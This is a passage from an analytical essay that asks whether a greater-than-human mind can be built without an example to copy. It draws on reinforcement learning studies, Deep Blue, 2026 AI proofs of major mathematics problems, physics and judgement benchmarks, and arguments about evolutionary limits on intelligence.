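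The same experiment shows how training can fail. When the researchers made early switching very rare in the examples, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. They found that success depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain at least one win with the hammer, and about 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch. When models that had failed to learn were given four or eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. The earlier failures came from too few attempts rather than a limit on the method, though the number needed for a sufficiently rare action could be impossibly large.

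*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models can learn behaviour that the base model almost never produces, provided the rewards are accurate and frequent enough to guide them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then resumed the usual training. The share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. But a teacher model wrote those solutions, so someone who believes that building a greater mind requires an example to copy can cite this result as support.

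Models that look things up as they work may gain more from training than models that only reason. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that take two searches, where the second depends on what the first finds. Out of 100 questions, the trained model could solve five that the base model never solved in 64 attempts, but could no longer solve one that the base model could. This is weak evidence, because the trained model also gained three and lost three out of 100 mathematics problems, which were unrelated to its training.

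Most of these experiments used small models, and by the end of 2026 much larger AI systems had proved theorems that no person had proved. The dispute does show that reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and that a base model trained on human work supplies the first ones.

### Text that a model writes for itself

The supply of human text is also limited. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, lists this as one of three ways human creators still limit what AI can do. The other two are that models learn inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text, and that they depend on training methods that human researchers can find.

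Yang tested whether a model could supplement a fixed supply of human text with text it wrote itself, without help from a stronger model. The method first finds pairs of related documents in the human text and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents from the real ones, and a language model trains on both.

The experiment compared training with self-written documents to two alternatives that used the same amount of computing. One model read the original text repeatedly, and another trained on 20 times as much distinct human text. The model with more human text answered questions better than the one that reread the original. Yang found that the self-written documents recovered roughly 43 per cent of that advantage for a model with three billion parameters and 58 per cent for one with six billion. For example, if repetition gave a score of 50 and the extra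 human text gave 60, the self-written documents would bring the smaller model to 54.3 and the larger one to 55.8.

The model gained from having more text, not better text. Its documents stayed on the topics of their sources but didn't just copy them, and some contained factual errors. Extra human text still helped more. Self-written text can help because, as with epiplexity, a learner with limited computing time may not learn everything it could from the original. But the experiment gives no reason to think that a model can improve its own writing merely by producing more of it, without a test like the one the rules of Go provide.

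In the last part of Yang's work, an AI system proposes changes to how other models learn, tests them in experiments, and develops the ideas that score best. Yang reports that the system can search more possible training methods than researchers could explore by hand.

### Einstein's equations

A learner can also go beyond a text by working out what follows from it. An appendix to Yang's thesis derives the Friedmann equations, which describe how a universe expands or contracts. These equations follow from Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implied more than Einstein was willing to accept.

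Einstein published his equations for gravity in 1915. Two years later he applied them to the whole universe and found that they did not allow it to stay the same size. He believed that it did, so he added a term to hold it still. In 1922 the Russian mathematician Alexander Friedmann showed that the equations allowed an expanding universe. Einstein first thought Friedmann had made a mistake. He later admitted that the mathematics was correct, but still did not believe it described the real universe.

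Einstein wrote that the universe was static, but Friedmann worked through Einstein's equations and found that it might be expanding. Someone who had learned physics only by imitating Einstein would have repeated his claim. Friedmann reached his result without a greater physicist's text to copy, though he was human, so the case does not show that a machine could draw conclusions beyond human reach. The equations alone could not show whether our universe was expanding. Edwin Hubble's measurements of distant galaxies, published in 1929, gave strong evidence that it was, and in 1931 Einstein gave up the extra term he had added to keep the universe static.

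## Are there examples already, and what would their absence show?

The absence premise is that no greater-than-human mind exists for people to draw on. Whether this is true depends on whether the mind must surpass any one person or humanity working together, and whether it must do so in one field or in nearly all. Several candidates already meet the easier standards, and some are centuries old.

### People, communities and markets

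A student who meets a great mathematician has an example of a mind greater than the student's own. This does not refute the absence premise, because the mathematician is human, but exceptional people can still serve as examples of parts of a greater mind. Nobody has ever been the best in the world at mathematics, poetry, medicine and law all at once. A mind that combined the abilities of the best living mathematician, poet, doctor and lawyer, much as Gassendi combined one person's wisdom with another's justice, would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, and people could find a living example of each ability. It would still fall short of Good's definition, because it would only equal the best person in each field.

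Scientific communities can do work that no individual could. In 2015 two teams at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, published a joint paper with more than 5,000 authors on their measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. No single author could have designed the accelerator, built the detectors and analysed the data. Markets also solve problems that no individual could. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose. Hayek argued that no planner could share out the remaining tin as well as the market does, because no planner knows what each manufacturer can do without.

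A market surpasses people at only one kind of problem, since it cannot prove a theorem or write a play. A scientific community surpasses any one scientist at nearly everything scientists do, so it fits Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence except in scale. A defender of the absence premise can argue that a community is not a mind, because nobody in it understands the whole result. But by that standard, an AI system made up of many cooperating programs might not count as a mind either, however much it achieved.

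Groups do not always surpass their best members. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move, and won in 62 moves.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, examining about 200 million positions a second. It was better at chess than the best individual human, so the premise that no example exists has been false for single fields since at least that year.

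Deep Blue was the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match, so its programmers had no such computer to copy. For chess, the argument's absence premise was true but its conclusion was false. Because people built Deep Blue themselves, it is a stronger objection to the argument than an alien machine would be. A defender has to say that the argument was never meant to cover chess players.

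### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is harder to dismiss in this way. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the work, who called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

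On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a long list of unknown values and many rules, each linking two of the values so that fixing one settles the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell cases where 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once from cases where no more than 1 per cent can. This means that a fast method for telling them apart would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

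Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, if the conjecture is true, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard for many practical problems. OpenAI also proved that L = BPL, which means that tossing coins doesn't let a program with very little memory solve any more problems. Few experts had doubted this, but many had tried to prove it.

Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper horribly written and thinks a more natural proof may exist. Her reaction is evidence that the model was not just repeating a known method.

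The same conjecture allows an unusually direct comparison between AI and human experts. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three researchers rushed to publish before the AI proof appeared. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent seven years on related problems. With two doctoral students, he had proved a version of the conjecture in which fixing one value leaves up to four possibilities for the other. He heard rumours about OpenAI on 11 September, and three days later the team posted a 95-page paper, though its result was weaker than OpenAI's.

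People chose the problems but seem to have given the model little help with most of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the other prompts contained.

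The release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of the total. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that OpenAI soon withdrew three results and repaired 14. Even a 6 per cent success rate is notable, because these were major open problems and most mathematicians never solve one.

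### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a simple estimate. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the estimate treats each whole number *x* as having a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129, which is well below the square root of a million (1,000). Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture implies that the difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

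Before the AI work, few people expected a proof. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said of the research that "nothing is happening". His colleague Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland ran checks on it that day and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves the standard statement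 of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and that several independently written checkers accept it.

Alpöge guided this proof much more than people seem to have guided most of OpenAI's. He had combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he directed Claude towards the corresponding situation for the whole numbers. By his account, Claude then suggested how long a crucial chain of constructions should be and handled areas of mathematics he had not mastered. He released the proof before he understood all of it.

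An earlier result depended less on a mathematician's ideas. In August, Anthropic announced a theorem on the same subject. Claude had been asked to try the hypothesis itself and found the theorem along the way. Claude is the paper's named author (Claude, 2026). Jarred Sumner, a member of staff, posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Alpöge and a colleague studied the finished argument and took responsibility for presenting it.

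Mathematicians have only begun to understand the November proof. Terence Tao (2026) remarked in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appears to use the full power of modern research in several areas. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide in conventional mathematical prose, but it relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. Aaronson thinks people will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

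A person working without AI may have proved the same result as Claude, perhaps earlier. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, which Vakil described as "all human, with no AI". Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been checking it for months, and Vakil said it looked good so far. If Masullo's proof is right, Claude's proof would still be far beyond the ability of nearly everyone, but it would not show that Claude had surpassed the best mathematicians on this problem.

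Claude and OpenAI's model learned from the mathematical literature, as every mathematician does, so they relied on human work even when they found things that no mathematician had found. These findings make them greater than the whole profession at certain problems, but not at mathematics as a whole, which also involves choosing questions, inventing concepts and deciding which explanations are worth having.

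### Calculations and judgement

Physics provides a broader test on smaller problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. People had chosen and precisely defined the problems, so the model only had to do the calculations.

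A typical problem would take a leading expert a day or less, so the result shows that the model is fast and reliable but is weaker evidence about whether it can do work that no expert could. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the answers were right and that the model had caught errors in the human solutions. The human-written answer key did not limit how well the model could do, because anyone who doubted an answer could redo the calculation.

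The results are much worse where calculation can't settle a disagreement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals on AI safety. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77 per cent for people.

Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points on 92 pairs, so the best model was only about two standard errors better than guessing. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two of them scored close to 50 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that had done so well in physics, scored lower.

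A score near 50 per cent on such a test probably means that current models are poor at this kind of judgement. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, but even a far better judge should agree with them about the obviously weak proposals, so it should score higher. People get better at this kind of judgement by seeing which projects succeed, often over several years, and training can reward a correct proof much sooner than a good choice of project.

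### Which versions survive

The absence premise has four versions, and the evidence affects them differently.

| The mind must surpass | In one field | In nearly all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | False since 1997 at the latest | False only if a community counts as a mind |
| Humanity working together | False for chess and for some mathematical problems | True |

Deep Blue refutes the version of the premise about one person and one field. The Unique Games proof refutes the claim that a machine cannot solve a problem that everyone who worked on it had failed to solve. The physics results refute the claim that a model can do no better than the people who wrote its answer key. TASTE supports the broad version of the premise, because a mind whose comparisons of research proposals are close to guesses is not greater than people in nearly all fields.

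The creator-limit principle is harder to defend than the absence premise, because it is supposed to hold for everything people make. A defender can count everyone whose writing went into a model as its makers, but none of them had proved the Unique Games Conjecture either. The principle can be defended only as a claim about intelligence as a whole, and the defender then has to explain why people can make something that surpasses them in each of several fields but not in all fields.

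Some critics restrict their claims a little more after each achievement. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game", in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing and ask him to wake them when it does the next. The complaint is unfair to someone who has always meant a mind greater in nearly every field, since Good and Bostrom set that standard decades ago. But restricting the claim to such minds makes it harder to defend. If people could not make a greater mind without an example because they could not conceive of one, the same difficulty should have stopped them from making a greater chess player. A defender of the restricted claim needs to explain why people would need an example to build a mind greater in nearly every field when they did not need one to build a greater chess player.

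### What the absence of an example would show

A more cautious objector might say that a missing example only makes success less likely. An *existence proof* is an actual case that shows a kind of thing is possible. Birds were an existence proof for heavier-than-air flight. The human brain is one for human-level intelligence, but there is no known existence proof for a mind greater than humanity in nearly every field.

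Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90 per cent chance that a mind greater than the human mind is possible, and that if it is possible, people have a 50 per cent chance of building one. Their overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. If they then found an example that they could not study, they would know that such a mind was possible, and their chance would rise to 50 per cent. Lacking an example therefore lowers their chance by only five percentage points. The difference would be much larger if they had started with serious doubts about whether such a mind was possible. An example they could take apart might also help them design their own.

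Nuclear reactors show that engineers can build something without copying an example or even knowing that one exists. Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial reactor in Chicago in 1942. Thirty years later, French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained the same kind of chain reaction about two billion years ago. Fermi's team didn't know about this natural example and relied on theory and on measurements of how uranium behaves.

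The absence of a greater mind on Earth is also only weak evidence that none is possible. The most intelligent species on any planet will find no species there more intelligent than itself. A million years ago, the most intelligent animals on Earth were early humans with much smaller brains than ours. One of them could have argued, with as much justification as we have now, that nothing more intelligent could exist because nothing more intelligent did, and would have been wrong.

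### From possible to feasible

*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) argues that greater minds are very probably possible and that people can probably build them. It counts a set of AI systems as superhuman if together they match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some, which is a lower standard than Good's.

1. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
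2. Nothing suggests that human brains are near the limit of what is possible.
3. Machines have some advantages that brains lack.
4. So superhuman AI is very probably physically possible.
5. If it is physically possible, people can probably make it.

No single brain matches the best person at every task, so one brain does not prove that anything could do so. AI Impacts considers a hypothetical case in which each brain can hold the knowledge for only one career. In that case, a machine that could do any job would need to store far more than a brain does and might cost far more to run. The group therefore uses the whole human population as its existence proof and counts only the cost of the person who does each task.

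For the second step, AI Impacts concedes that people are already close to the limit at some things. No machine could choose lunch from a menu much better than a person does, for example. But human play in games such as Go left plenty of room for improvement, and a machine may do even the simple tasks faster or more cheaply.

The fifth step is the most doubtful, and AI Impacts gives a good example of how such a step can fail. The water at Niagara Falls has just moved in a particular pattern for ten minutes, so that pattern is physically possible. But people may never be able to reproduce it. They would have to turn the phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into a description of where all the water was, and then put the water there. Even a tiny error would soon grow into a large one.

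AI Impacts says these problems do not seem to affect superhuman AI, but it dismisses the first too quickly, because "a mind better than ours at every task" is also only an outline conception. AI Impacts itself mentions a similar difficulty with hash functions, which scramble a message into a short code. Anyone can check whether a message produces a given code, but finding a message that does may be practically impossible.

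Building a greater mind is a more promising goal than reproducing the last ten minutes at Niagara or finding a message from its hash code, for two reasons. Many different designs might produce a mind better than ours, whereas only one arrangement of water would reproduce those ten minutes. Engineers can also improve a design step by step wherever they can measure partial success, as they can with chess programs, because a slightly better program wins slightly more games. With a good hash function, a message that is almost right gives a code that looks completely wrong, so a searcher can't tell whether the search is getting closer.

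Some sceptics also reject the first step. They argue that a brain proves only that brains are possible, and is not evidence about a computer running a program. People cannot predict even a double pendulum for long, so these sceptics see no reason to expect a computer to reproduce a mind. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that brains alone settle the matter. But there is now evidence from computers too, because the proofs of 2026 show that a program can do advanced mathematics, whether or not it works anything like a brain.

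### Faster signals and bigger heads

The advantages in AI Impacts' third step are mostly physical. AI Impacts cites the limits on energy and head size that Aaronson mentioned to Pinker, and it takes the speed of each kind of hardware from Bostrom's figures, as summarized by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

| | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second in one component | Hundreds at most | About 2 billion | About 10 million |
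| Speed of signals | Hundreds of metres per second at most | 300 million metres per second | About 1 million |

Signal speed limits how large a mind can usefully be. At 100 metres per second, a nerve signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a small country could pass messages from one side to the other about as quickly as a brain does. A program also does not get tired, and engineers can copy it, edit it and replace its faulty parts.

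None of this guarantees better thinking. A neuron does more each time it fires than a computer does in one tick of its clock, so the ratio of ten million greatly overstates how much faster a machine would think. The physical comparison best supports Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence. It supports the quality form only indirectly, by showing that evolution worked within limits that engineers can ignore.

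### What differences between people show

People vary a great deal in ability although their brains are nearly identical. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this variation does not show that a small change in design produces a large gain in intelligence, because the cleverest people may have the same design as everyone else in better working order. The variation therefore also does not show that engineers who build a machine as intelligent as an average person will soon build one that surpasses Einstein.

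Grace uses the example of a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, an afternoon's work may make it fast, because its builders have already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car. By contrast, someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour may have two centuries of work ahead. Grace adds that a dead brain closely resembles a living one. AI became more capable than dead people long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass living people.

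She suggests that harmful mutations may explain much of the variation. New ones keep appearing as natural selection removes old ones, so some people would carry more than others no matter how hard the design was to improve. Variation among people therefore tells us little about how hard it is to build a better mind.

Grace's suggestion, if right, has another consequence that she does not discuss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 places in the genome can each carry a fault that slightly lowers intelligence, and that each is faulty in one person out of ten. The average person would then have 100 faults, and the luckiest of eight billion people would have about 45. If the effects simply add up, a person with no faults would surpass the luckiest person in intelligence by nearly as much as the luckiest surpasses the average.

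On this account, even the most gifted people fall well short of what the human design allows. The effects may not simply add together, since nobody has observed a person near the bottom of that range. But the case shows how a greater mind could be possible without any new principle or living example.

### Ceilings on evolved and built minds

James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that natural selection cannot produce minds much more intelligent than ours anywhere. He describes two ceilings on intelligence, the lower of which applies to animals without language. Cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, so they can live together only in small groups, which limits their intelligence. Chimpanzees, for example, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Miles thinks that of more than a billion species, only humans have passed this ceiling, which they did when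 their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas.

He argues that this success sets a ceiling on intelligence, because once culture holds large groups together, natural selection no longer acts on their behaviour and cannot make them cleverer. Every intelligent species would therefore stop at about our level. Aliens might have better technology than ours, but they would be no cleverer than ordinary people.

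The argument for the upper ceiling is weak. Culture can create selection pressures as well as remove them. For instance, genes that let adults digest milk spread in several populations after people began to keep cattle. Even if selection for intelligence stops when culture begins, different species might have reached different levels by then.

If Miles is right, however, the absence premise is considerably stronger, because people could search the whole universe and never find a naturally evolved mind much greater than their own. He does not extend this ceiling to AI. He worries that advanced AI may develop through competition and lack human compassion, which would be dangerous if it were also more intelligent than we are.

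His reasons also would not apply to machines, since engineers can keep selecting programs for intelligence for as long as they like. A training run that rewards correct proofs keeps rewarding them even after the program reaches its makers' level.

Kelly's suggestion that people may fall below some threshold is different, because it concerns the makers rather than what they make. Chimpanzees show that such thresholds exist. They use tools and learn from one another, but nobody expects them to build a computer. They also show that an example is not enough to get a species over the threshold. Some chimpanzees have lived all their lives among people, whose minds are greater than theirs, without coming any closer to making such a mind. If people are in the same position, finding a greater mind to study might not help them either.

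Kelly gives no way to tell where the threshold lies, and people cannot find it just by examining their own abilities. The machines they have built are better evidence, since these include machines that outplay them at chess and solve mathematical problems they had failed to solve. People might still be unable to build one with better judgement about research, and TASTE is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But the methods are only a few years old, so their poor results cannot show whether the obstacle is permanent.

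Some limits apply to every machine. Fox (2024) recalls in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that experts once said no machine would ever invent a logical proof or beat a top professional at Go. He concludes that such predictions are usually naive, with two exceptions: no machine will break the laws of physics, and none will compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute given enough time and memory.

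Fox thinks the second limit follows from known physics. A quantum computer could simulate any physical process, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though it might take enormously longer. If he is right, both limits apply to human brains as much as to machines. Neither limit rules out a machine that finds in an afternoon what people would need a million years to work out.
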